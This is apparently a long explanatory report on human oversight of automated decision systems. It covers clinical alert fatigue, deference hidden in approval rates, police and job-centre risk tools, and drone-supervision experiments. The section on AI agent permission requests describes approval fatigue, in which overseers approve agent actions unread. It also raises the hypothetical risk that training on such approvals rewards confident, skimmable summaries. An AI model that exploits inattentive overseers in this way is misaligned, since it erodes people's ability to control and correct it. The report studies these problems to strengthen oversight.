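If the alert caught all 20 sick patients, the share of true alerts would rise only to 17 per cent, because the 98 false ones would remain. For half of the alerts to be true, the system could wrongly flag only about 1.6 per cent of healthy patients.

The alert is still informative, because a flagged patient has a 14 per cent chance of sepsis, compared with 2 per cent for patients in general and less than half a per cent for those without an alert. That is a good reason to check on the patient, but a much weaker reason to give a treatment that could harm her, since six out of seven flagged patients don't have sepsis. A hospital can sensibly require a clinician to check on every flagged patient and leave treatment to the clinician's judgement.

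The real figures are similar. Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's model on nearly 32,000 hospital stays in the Boston area, of which 3.3 per cent involved sepsis. At a threshold of 25, the model caught 62 per cent of the cases and wrongly flagged about 12 per cent of the other stays. Sepsis was present in 14.5 per cent of the flagged stays, so there were about six false alerts for every true one. Staff never saw the scores during the test, so their reactions couldn't affect the results.

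Even this figure overstates the model's performance, because it counts each stay once. A nurse gets repeated alerts over hours or days, and most come when the patient isn't about to develop sepsis. When the researchers checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a high score, only about 4 per cent of the positive predictions were right, or 24 false alarms for each true one.

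Some hospitals mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with Epic's sepsis model by silencing its alert for eight hours each time it fired. The model's ability to tell higher-risk from lower-risk patients fell from 0.62 to 0.53 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They suggest that patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off a false alert early, which silences the later alert that would have mattered. Northern Light Health's system normally waits 48 hours before repeating a sepsis alert for the same patient, unless the patient goes into shock. Its rules differ from Epic's model, so the result may not carry over, but the hospital faces the same trade-off between sparing nurses and warning them again.

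Tuttle and colleagues used a version of the model that Epic hadn't adjusted to local patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied adjusted versions at four health systems across about 227,000 hospital visits. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. The new model performed better than the old one at every site. In the cases it caught, its score typically crossed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before clinicians' orders showed that they suspected sepsis. So Beebe's sense that the alerts come too late, formed before this version was widely tested, isn't true everywhere.

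The threshold needed to catch that 60 per cent was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far more false alarms or miss far more cases than it expected. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many false alarms and missed cases the nurses will deal with, and a nurse can't tell from an alert how cautious that person was.

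### Ignored alerts and forced responses

Frequent false alarms can lead staff either to ignore alerts or to follow them all, depending largely on the effort and risk involved in dismissing one. Suppose the nurse with 114 alerts can clear each with a click. If she dismisses them all unread, she'll be right 86 per cent of the time. If she instead has to call a physician and risk discipline whenever she disagrees, it's easier to draw blood from all 114 patients. Either way, she doesn't use her judgement to separate the 16 sick patients from the other 98.

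Prescribing alerts are usually easy to dismiss. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that clinicians can override more than 90 per cent of medication alerts, and that repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians dismiss true warnings too. In a survey for *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 76 per cent of physicians found alerts helpful, but 55 per cent admitted to dismissing them unread. The researchers then removed two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 messages a month, and saw no significant change in prescribing, so those messages had apparently interrupted physicians without influencing them much.

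However, a high override rate doesn't prove that people have stopped thinking. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* looked at 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Users overrode 742 (60 per cent). In 650 of those cases, the reason they selected was that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some may have picked the first plausible reason on the list, but others were probably getting better evidence before changing a prescription.

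Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite a 2022 study by Alahmadi and colleagues which found that analysts who watch computer networks for attacks learn to ignore types of alarm that harmless local behaviour explains. They call this rational. If a company's backup software sets off the same alarm every night, an analyst gains nothing by investigating it for the hundredth time. But the analyst may then also ignore a real attack that looks like the backup. Conklin and colleagues also cite a 2023 industry report in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, considered 83 per cent of them false and couldn't deal with two-thirds.

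Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that he estimates about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. That share would be much lower than for the sepsis models, but hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Mitchell said he could spend close to an hour following up false alerts, because he has to call the attending physician and both of them have to write a report. Kaiser says that its tools support clinicians, that care teams make the decisions, and that it tests and monitors the systems. All of this can be true even though the policy requires staff to spend time on false alerts.

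Conklin and colleagues argue that constant overload pushes operators towards either abandoning the display or rubber-stamping what it shows. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital in early 2025 and classed 27 per cent as trusting AI too much, 32 per cent as resisting it and 41 per cent as in between. Of the factors studied, alert fatigue was most strongly associated with intending to override alerts. Moral distress partly accounted for this link, which was weaker among nurses who felt safer speaking up in their team. The nurses answered only once and reported what they intended to do, so the survey can't show that fatigue causes overrides. Nurses who already distrust the system may find its alerts more tiring.

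### An alert built on nurses' concern

Hospital software can also treat a nurse's deliberate decision as missed care. *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (Rossetti, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A patient is due for insulin with a meal, but the meal is late. The patient's blood sugar is normal, and insulin without food could make it dangerously low, so the nurse withholds the dose and gives the patient crackers. An AI agent tasked with shortening hospital stays finds no insulin in the record and recommends that a junior doctor give the dose, in line with the protocol. The doctor does so, and the patient's blood sugar falls to a critical level.

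Rossetti, a nurse and informatics researcher at Columbia University, led the development of the CONCERN Early Warning System, which uses such departures from routine as evidence. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on her more often and at unusual times, and their notes in the record reflect this. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, other staff rarely look at these notes, although a nurse's concern can be a valid reason to intervene before the patient's vital signs change. CONCERN turns these patterns into an hourly rating of low, medium or high risk, which the whole care team can see. A raised rating is meant to make staff work out what is wrong. Patricia Dykes, one of the researchers, said that a tool used in this way could increase nurses' autonomy.

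The researchers tested CONCERN in 74 units at four hospitals in two health systems between October 2020 and October 2022, randomly assigning 37 units to use it and 37 to continue with usual care. The trial covered 60,893 adult patients and excluded those receiving only comfort care or with orders not to resuscitate. Rossetti reports that with CONCERN, the risk of death was 35.6 per cent lower, the risk of sepsis was 7.5 per cent lower, and patients went home more than half a day sooner on average. Patients in the CONCERN units were also about 25 per cent more likely to move to intensive care, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. Since fewer patients died, the increase probably reflects earlier rescue more than needless transfers.

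This is much stronger evidence than a nurse's account or a union survey, because the researchers compared what happened to patients in randomly chosen units. But a drop of more than a third in the risk of death is surprisingly large for a rating on a screen, and Rossetti is a named inventor on a patent application for the technology, so a trial by an independent group would be valuable. Because this trial compared CONCERN with usual care, rather than with a version that forced nurses to follow a protocol, it can't show how much of the benefit came from leaving the response to staff. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* makes the related point that results may depend on the whole path from collecting data to treating the patient, not just on the algorithm's accuracy.

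CONCERN also depends on nurses having some freedom in how they work. Rossetti notes that entries nurses make only because rules require them vary too little to provide a signal. If a hospital made all nurses check every patient on the same strict schedule, the record would no longer show which patients worried them.

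## How often do operators approve what the AI proposes?

An approval rate does not show how often operators gave up their own judgment. Suppose two caseworkers each decide 100 benefit claims with a system's recommendation on the screen. On her own, the first would have decided 20 claims differently from the system, but she follows its recommendation in 18 of them. The second would have differed in only two, and she keeps her own view in both. Their employer's log shows 98 approvals and two overrides for each caseworker.

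The first caseworker deferred to the system in 90 per cent of her disagreements with it, and the second in none. The first probably ratified most of the other 80 recommendations as well, even though she agreed with them. An agreement rate does not distinguish cases where an operator agrees with the system from cases where she defers to it.

Deferring isn't necessarily a mistake, since the system may be right far more often than the caseworker. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) doesn't measure reliance by the acceptance rate. Lai and Tan had run an experiment that measured trust by how often people accepted recommendations, and the paper re-examines it by looking at the payoffs those people's decisions earned instead.

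### What would the operator have decided alone?

The most direct way to tell the two caseworkers apart is to ask for their answers before showing them the AI's recommendation. In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022), participants judged individual students from their data, then saw an AI's recommendation and answered again. The difference between the two answers measures how much the recommendation changed that person's judgment in that case. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also treats reliance as the case-by-case difference between decisions with and without AI, a comparison missing from some earlier work on over-reliance.

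Making a provisional judgement first makes people less likely to follow a recommendation, so this design probably underestimates deference in jobs where operators see the recommendation as soon as they open the file. Researchers can avoid the problem by randomly assigning people to judge the same cases with or without recommendations. If unaided caseworkers match the system in 80 per cent of cases and those who see its recommendations match it in 98 per cent, the recommendations account for the difference. Because this difference is an average, it doesn't show which caseworkers deferred, and shifts towards the recommendations can be cancelled out by shifts away from them.

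Neither design reveals much about the second caseworker, because she disagreed with the AI only twice. An operator who accepts the AI's recommendation in half of her disagreements would still have a one in four chance of keeping her own view both times. To learn more about her, a researcher can plant wrong recommendations in cases that people usually get right.

In a pilot study for *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants followed 62 per cent of wrong recommendations given without an explanation and 71 per cent of those given with predicted outcomes. Some of these participants would have made the same mistakes without any advice, so the 62 per cent figure overstates how often the advice caused the mistake. To measure that, researchers also need to know how people perform unaided.

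All these methods start from a recommendation, but an operator can also defer when the system proposes nothing. In interviews for *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, several nurses described staff who suspected that a patient was deteriorating but didn't act, because the risk score was still below the threshold for a response. A hospital's override statistics would leave these cases out, because there was no alert to approve or override.

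### Nurses with right and wrong predictions

In an experiment published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, Morey, Rayo and Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, tested what happens when an AI's predictions are wrong in cases that nurses can handle well alone. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. They each reviewed ten patient cases in a simulated remote-monitoring task and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's percentage prediction that the patient would need emergency care, its annotations on relevant data, both, or neither.

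*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants performed 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading.

These percentages are changes in how well participants told emergency patients from the others, relative to how well they did so without AI. They aren't error rates, and a decline can exceed 100 per cent. Suppose that, without AI, participants rate their concern at 7 on average for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. A 60 per cent improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100 per cent decline would close it, so that they worried equally about both groups. A 120 per cent decline would reverse it, leaving them 0.6 points more worried about the patients who were not emergencies.

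This is good evidence of deference, because participants without AI found some of the same cases easy, but we can't tell from it how many participants deferred. The gap would close if everyone moved partway towards the wrong prediction, or if some people adopted it completely and others ignored it.

The annotations made little difference when participants also saw a prediction, even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". A less prominent display might have had less influence.

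Fear of blame is an unlikely explanation, since students doing a course exercise don't face the discipline that the nurse Melissa Beebe feared at UC Davis. In the researchers' follow-up analyses, participants could not reliably recognise which predictions were right, and the researchers don't attribute the result to lack of effort. Experienced nurses at a bedside might do better, because they can examine the patient, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to settle that.

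### 228 evaluators and a persuasive explanation

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment, led from Harvard Business School, that compared people's decisions with and without AI on the same proposals. The proposals came from a health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. The researchers randomly picked 48 of the 531 entries, and 228 people decided which should go on to the next round. Of the 228 people, 72 were experts connected with MIT Solve and 156 were students or recent graduates.

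GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had already assessed each entry against five criteria. MIT Solve regarded three as factual, such as whether the product had reached the prototype stage. The other two required more personal judgement, such as whether the entry was worth an outside reviewer's time. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random. The conditions were no recommendations, "pass" or "fail" recommendations only, and recommendations with a written rationale. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each entry.

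The table shows how often evaluators' decisions matched the AI's recommendations. Evaluators in the first column didn't see the recommendations, so their figures show how often evaluators would have agreed with the AI anyway.

| The AI's recommendation | No recommendation shown | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
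| Fail on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Evaluators who saw only the AI's recommendations agreed with it 73 per cent of the time, but would have agreed 54 per cent of the time without them. That 19-point difference means that, of the 46 in every 100 decisions where evaluators would otherwise have disagreed with the AI, they switched to its view in at least 19, or about 41 per cent. When evaluators also saw a rationale, they switched in at least 21 of the 46, or about 46 per cent. The true shares are higher if some evaluators moved away from the AI's view after seeing it.

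Agreement was highest when the AI recommended a pass, but these recommendations changed the fewest decisions, about 10 in 100. Recommendations with a rationale changed about 32 decisions in 100 when the AI failed an entry on a matter of judgement, where agreement was lowest. Agreement rates alone would therefore be a misleading guide to where people deferred to the AI.

The rationale, a fluent text of around 200 words, increased agreement by about 12 points on matters of judgement and made no significant difference elsewhere. Lane and colleagues stress that such a text is a plausible justification, not an account of how the model arrived at its answer. The overall effects were similar for experts and non-experts.

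Among evaluators who had a rationale for failing an entry on a factual criterion, those who clicked around the entry more were more likely to override the AI. Closer reading may have exposed mistakes, but people who already doubted the recommendation may also have clicked more to find a reason to reject it.

The unaided agreement rate of 54 per cent depends partly on how strict the researchers made the AI. They had it fail any entry that scored below 75 per cent on any criterion, a cut-off they call somewhat arbitrary. It passed only 20 of the 48 entries, while unaided evaluators passed 68 per cent of those they saw. A more lenient cut-off would probably have produced fewer disagreements, and so fewer chances for evaluators to defer to the AI. Even the unaided evaluators could open an AI-generated summary of each entry.

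In the conference version of *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), both groups with AI did better across 3,002 decisions than people working alone, so evaluators who followed the AI were not simply being misled. The versions of the study differ on whether recommendations with a rationale beat having no AI, but in each, the rationale brought no improvement over the recommendation alone. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that a newer version concludes that rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which an evaluator correctly rejects a flawed recommendation.

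### Police officers and job centres

Public agencies rarely record what their staff would have decided alone, so evidence from real workplaces is harder to interpret. The Spanish police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a current or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software rates the risk of further violence at one of five levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determines how much protection the woman gets, from occasional discreet checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest.

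*La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), an official account, reports that police made more than three million risk assessments in just over ten years. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, cites a 2014 thesis by Zurita Bayona for the much-quoted finding that officers left the risk level unchanged in 95 per cent of cases.

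The audit also describes this figure as 95 per cent of officers choosing not to alter the score, which is different from 95 per cent of scores being left unaltered. Ninety-five per cent of scores would stay the same if every officer changed one score in 20, or if one officer in 20 changed every score and the rest changed none.

The 95 per cent figure alone doesn't establish Eticas's conclusion that officers are delegating their agency to the system. Officers can raise the risk level but not lower it, according to a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database. An officer who thinks a woman is in less danger than the software indicates therefore has to leave the level unchanged, and is counted as agreeing with it. Officers can also use their judgement earlier, when they decide how to record the woman's answers. If an officer records a threat as serious, the level may come out as she expected,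 and she has no reason to change it.

The audit cites research suggesting that officers become less willing to question the system when they have more work. A heavy caseload doesn't make the scores more accurate, so if busy officers change fewer of them, at least some of the agreement is due to a lack of time.

Most women get a low score, so an officer who never changes the scores will mostly approve limited protection. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that 83 per cent of Spain's 92,000 active cases were rated as facing little risk. About 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those at low risk had reported being harmed again. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the police had assessed with VioGén, 55 of the women had one of these two ratings. An officer who accepts a low score may therefore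 leave a woman in danger, but these figures don't establish whether the officer could have known that the score was too low. Spain trains its officers to overrule the system when the evidence warrants it, and has since overhauled the system, as The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports.

In Poland, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, and the rules made it hard for clerks to change the result, according to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. Clerks entered answers from fixed lists, one of which had 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. HIIG reports that 2 per cent of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* adds that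 people couldn't appeal against their profile, and that the roughly one-third whom the tool classed as lacking "employment potential" lost access to most employment programmes.

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent concluded that the system should change. These percentages count job centres, not clerks or decisions, but they show that staff can process many cases in line with a system they consider useless. The labour ministry repeatedly refused to release the profiling tool's criteria to researchers, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, so outsiders couldn't easily work out which profiles a clerk should have questioned.

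### Permission requests from AI agents

An *AI agent* is a system that carries out tasks in many steps, such as editing files, running programs and sending messages. Many agents ask their users for permission before certain steps, which is meant to give users control over every important one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how users approve one request after another to keep the agent working, and stop paying close attention to what they are approving. This is known as *approval fatigue*.

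Suppose one request in 200 would do harm, and each takes 30 seconds to read properly. A user who reads them all spends 100 minutes for every harmful one she finds. That is worthwhile if the likely harm is a deleted customer database, but if it is a misnamed file that takes a minute to fix, she is better off approving everything unread. A habit formed on hundreds of trivial requests persists when a serious one appears, especially if both come in the same small box with the same button.

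Thirty seconds may also be optimistic. A user judging whether an agent should run a command has to know what the command does, what the agent has done so far and what it plans to do next. Agents produce this information faster than people can read it, and spread it across plans, tool calls and messages. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced software developers coped by treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and by assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

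Users also have their own reasons to approve what an agent proposes. Someone who has asked an agent to build a website wants the website, and each refusal delays her own work, whereas a nurse who checks an alert has no stake in its being right. More reliable agents don't solve this problem and may make it worse. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Bastani and Cachon suggesting that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee AI as it becomes more reliable.

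*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on other people's research, and it doesn't measure what share of approvals users give without reading the request. Developers treat the problem as real. The paper's sources on approval fatigue include a 2026 engineering article in which Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code, describes an "auto mode" as "a safer way to skip permissions".

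An organisation could look for approval fatigue in its own records. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, whether people spend no more time on complicated actions than on simple ones, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. All of these signs are ambiguous, because a user who has learned what to look for will also read faster. The override rate may also fall because the agent has improved.

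Planted errors are more informative. If an agent asks to delete the wrong folder as a test and the user approves, she either didn't read the request or didn't understand it. The same test would soon distinguish the two caseworkers with identical logs. But the test puts staff under surveillance, as the paper acknowledges, and managers could use the results to rate individual employees. People who know about the test may also learn to spot planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

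High approval rates can also lead developers to mistake deference for agreement, the same problem seen with the caseworkers. Companies often use people's reactions to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, and the developer counts each approval as a success, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, not as something they have observed.

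### Operators who resist

Operators also reject a lot of advice, as clinicians do with medication alerts and some American judges do with risk tools. Even in the MIT Solve experiment, evaluators who saw a rationale rejected a quarter of the AI's recommendations. When the AI recommended failing an entry on a matter of judgement, they rejected 44 per cent of its recommendations.

People who often go against an AI's advice don't necessarily do so when it is wrong. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports results for 99 participants who were given only the AI's explanations. On average, they sided with the AI 54 per cent of the time when it was wrong (over-reliance) and departed from it 41 per cent of the time when it was right (under-reliance). They therefore sided with it only five percentage points more often when it was right (59 per cent), which shows little ability to tell good advice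 from bad.

Overrides can also affect groups of people differently. Axios' *In AI we trust — too much* (2019) describes a Harvard experiment in which participants departed from automated risk assessments and were more likely to lower their own risk predictions for white defendants and raise them for black defendants. In an early working paper on Kentucky's bail reform, Albright found that judges were more likely to set harsher conditions than the system recommended when the defendant was black. A court that counted only its total overrides would miss this racial difference.

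## How does having fewer options affect autonomy and responsibility?

Some systems recommend one option and block the others. The rail controller's screen could show all six permitted actions but let her click only "hold". She could then approve the software's choice, or do nothing and let the second train leave. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such restrictions on 274 people supervising simulated delivery drones.

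### Seven seconds to save a drone

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each watched ten 40-second videos filmed from a drone, alongside readings such as altitude, battery level and wind speed. Shortly before the end of each video, a sound warned that the drone was in trouble because of bad weather, a technical fault or an obstacle. Ten seconds later the video disappeared and six actions appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. Participants had seven seconds to pick one.

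Everyone saw all six actions, but only one of the four groups could choose from all six. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it didn't recommend, leaving four, two or one available, depending on the group. In each of the first nine scenarios, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out. After each choice, participants explained their reasons in writing and learned whether the drone had survived. In the tenth scenario, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would experience at least one.

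After the first, fifth, ninth and tenth scenarios, participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two statements measured perceived autonomy. One was "I can make decisions about how to prevent crashes independently". The other, which was scored in reverse, was that the available actions restricted them so much that they could hardly make their own decisions. Two more statements were about whether the work was important and meaningful.

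### The last alternative matters most

On average, participants with one option felt less autonomous than each of the other groups. They found the task less meaningful than people with two or six options did, and less demanding than people with four or six did. An easier task isn't necessarily less of a strain, since strain also depends on control. Participants with one option also decided faster and saved more drones than everyone else. Overall, the researchers found no reliable differences between two, four and six options, and the number of options didn't affect how much people enjoyed the task. The published version, *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), reports the same main results.

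The gain in accuracy follows almost directly from the design, since a participant with one option saved the drone by clicking the only working button in time. More surprisingly, people with two options did no better overall than people with six, probably because the researchers left in the wrong actions that people had picked most often in an earlier study. Greying out "fly lower" doesn't help someone who would never have chosen it. In the first scenario, people with six options were about 15 percentage points less accurate than people with two, but by the ninth this gap had almost closed.

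The table shows average ratings, calculated from the researchers' statistical model.

| Rating (1–7) | Options | Scenario 1 | Scenario 5 | Scenario 9 | Scenario 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | One | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| | Two | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| | Four | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| | Six | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Meaningfulness | One | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| | Two | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
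| | Four | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| | Six | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Faas and colleagues conclude that the effects of having only one option grew over time. This is clearest for meaningfulness. The gap between participants with one option and those with six widened at every measurement, from 0.3 points to 0.9, mainly because those with one option came to find the task less meaningful. The gap in autonomy roughly doubled between the first and fifth scenarios, then stayed about the same. Participants gave their last ratings just after the unavoidable crash, which may have affected the groups differently.

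The autonomy ratings are also less informative than they look because one of the two statements almost describes the experiment. A low score partly shows that participants noticed the grey buttons. Even so, people with a single option initially rated their autonomy slightly above the midpoint of the scale. Some may have felt they were deciding because they had studied the video and agreed with the AI. The statements about meaningfulness don't mention options, so the decline in those ratings is better evidence that the restriction changed how people saw their work.

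Two, four and six options may still feel different, even though the study found no reliable difference between them. The researchers planned for enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, and with fewer than 70 people in each group, they could easily have missed a small one.

### Does feeling autonomous improve decisions?

Among participants with at least two options, those who felt more autonomous also made better decisions. Each extra point on the seven-point autonomy scale was associated with about five percentage points more accuracy, after adjusting for the number of options and the scenario. This association does not show that designers can improve performance by making operators feel autonomous, although the title of the published version states that autonomy and meaningfulness "shape" performance.

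But this finding is a correlation, because the researchers controlled how many options people had, not how autonomous they felt. Someone who understood the readings well would probably have saved more drones and also felt more able to decide on their own.

Success may also have made people feel autonomous. Participants learned whether the drone had crashed before they filled in each questionnaire, so those who had just saved it had more reason to agree that they could prevent crashes independently than those who had just crashed it. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that motivation and performance probably influence each other. A better test would change how autonomous people feel while keeping the options, information and difficulty the same.

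People who found the task more meaningful or enjoyable were no more accurate, but they took about a tenth of a second longer to decide for each additional point on the scale. They may have thought harder, or the others may have wanted to finish sooner.

### Responsibility for a crash nobody could prevent

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) report how responsible the same participants felt after the tenth scenario. Those with one option felt less morally responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, and the other three groups didn't differ reliably from one another. People with one option also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about the situation. These judgements fit a common view in philosophy that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she contributed to it and knew enough about what she was doing.

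The responsibility participants gave up didn't clearly move to anyone else. They held the AI's developer about equally responsible whether they had one option or six. The researchers' summary reports the same result for the AI itself, but their test found a difference between the groups with one and six options. Ratings of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total, so this doesn't prove that responsibility disappeared. But keeping a human in the process may not give an organisation someone who feels answerable for the result.

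Participants with one button were right that they couldn't have prevented the tenth drone's crash. Participants with six buttons couldn't have prevented it either, but they felt more responsible, presumably because they thought another button would have worked. Giving operators more options can therefore make them feel responsible for an outcome they couldn't change.

### Pseudo-choices

Faas and colleagues conclude from these results that designers of safety-critical systems may be able to remove ineffective options without making operators feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. The earlier paper reaches the same conclusion about autonomy.

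Both papers warn that a designer could abuse this finding by offering *pseudo-choices*, which let people feel that they are deciding but make little practical difference. The rail software might let the controller choose whether to hold a train with its doors open or closed, but not whether to hold it. She might well feel in charge, but she would only be ratifying the software's decision to hold the train. If the passengers then missed a connection, her employer could point out that she had made a choice.

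The option to refuse can also be a pseudo-choice. Participants in the drone study could reject every available action, but rejecting them all couldn't save the drone, and participants deliberately did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues cite Sterz and colleagues, who argue that oversight based on pseudo-choices is ineffective and shouldn't satisfy legal requirements for human oversight.

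A pseudo-choice can be hard to tell from a real one. Faas and colleagues write that oversight would become ineffective if an AI left the operator one suitable and one unsuitable action. Their own two-option condition seems similar, since one action saved the drone and the other crashed it, but the wrong action looked plausible, so participants had to think about it. Because the AI always kept the right action, offering a second one could only make the result worse. It gave participants a real say over whether the drone crashed, but it also led to more crashes.

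A second option becomes more valuable if the AI is sometimes wrong and the operator can sometimes tell. To find out whether that is so, a designer would have to do more than count the buttons on a screen: they would have to look for realistic cases where the operator has good reason to choose the alternative, and check that choosing it changes the result.

### A suggestion or a decision

In the drone experiment, people with one option could only approve it or let the drone crash, but in many jobs an operator who rejects a suggestion can do something else. Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues (2024), in *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect*, studied this arrangement with 102 students on a simulated snowshoe assembly line in France. Each student acted as the last worker on the line, checked 30 nearly finished snowshoes, six of which had errors, and completed the sound ones.

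One group of students checked snowshoes for errors without AI. In a second group, the AI decided whether each snowshoe had an error, and the students carried out its decision. In a third, the AI suggested an answer, and the students made the final decision. Students who received suggestions felt more autonomous than those who carried out the AI's decisions. They also identified more with the purpose of the task, a form of motivation that the researchers connect with finding work meaningful.

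The researchers then took the AI away and gave the students another 30 snowshoes. Those who had practised under full automation were less accurate at finding errors than those who had practised with suggestions. However, judging from the statistics, this comparison covered only about 30 people, probably because the others did different versions of the second task.

Students who worked without AI made every decision themselves, but they didn't feel reliably more autonomous than those who carried out the AI's decisions. Passalacqua and colleagues suggest that checking snowshoes unaided made people feel less free because it is so repetitive. If they are right, an AI can make workers feel more autonomous by taking over the dull part of a job, even though it influences their decisions.

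An important flaw in the experiment is that the AI that made decisions was always right, while the AI that made suggestions missed one of the six errors, and students knew in advance how reliable it was. The students with suggestions therefore had both the power to disagree and a reason to use it, and we can't tell which made them feel more autonomous. The power to reject a suggestion might feel much less valuable if the suggestions were never wrong.

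In *Safeguarding worker psychosocial well-being in the age of AI*, Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues (2025) also studied 102 participants on a simulated manufacturing line. They argue that automating part of a decision can support people's sense of autonomy, competence and meaning up to a "critical boundary", beyond which these benefits can decline. They advise companies to use systems whose suggestions workers can confirm or override.

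The drone results broadly fit such a boundary, since most of the change came when people lost their last alternative. But the MIT Solve evaluators could also confirm or override each recommendation, and they often gave up their own view. Even when a system makes workers feel autonomous, they may still end up just approving much of what it proposes.

### Control over help and explanations

An operator can also have some control over the help she gets. *Design Foundations for AI Assisted Decision-Making*, by de Vreede, Raghavan and de Vreede, describes an experiment in which 423 American students solved a logic puzzle by assigning roles and working hours to four employees. A scripted chatbot supplied the clues. Some students could ask it for more information and choose what kind, while others got everything automatically. Students who could ask rated their autonomy about 0.6 points higher on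 a seven-point scale. Those who felt more autonomous tended to be more satisfied with the chatbot.

They didn't solve the puzzle any better. The researchers conclude that perceived autonomy goes with lower accuracy, but they found this only in a statistical model that included several other variables. The simple correlation was 0.03, practically zero. Faas and colleagues suspect that the students who had to ask for help used less of it, although de Vreede and colleagues say everyone received the same information. The results don't support the idea that people who feel autonomous generally decide better.

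Even the wording of a recommendation can affect how autonomous people feel. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) showed 557 business students ten workplace scenarios, such as hiring someone or choosing a supplier. Everyone got the same AI recommendations, but half saw only a brief statement, while the other half also saw six to eight bullet points explaining the AI's reasons. Students then rated statements about whether the decision would feel like their own and whether they would control the outcome.

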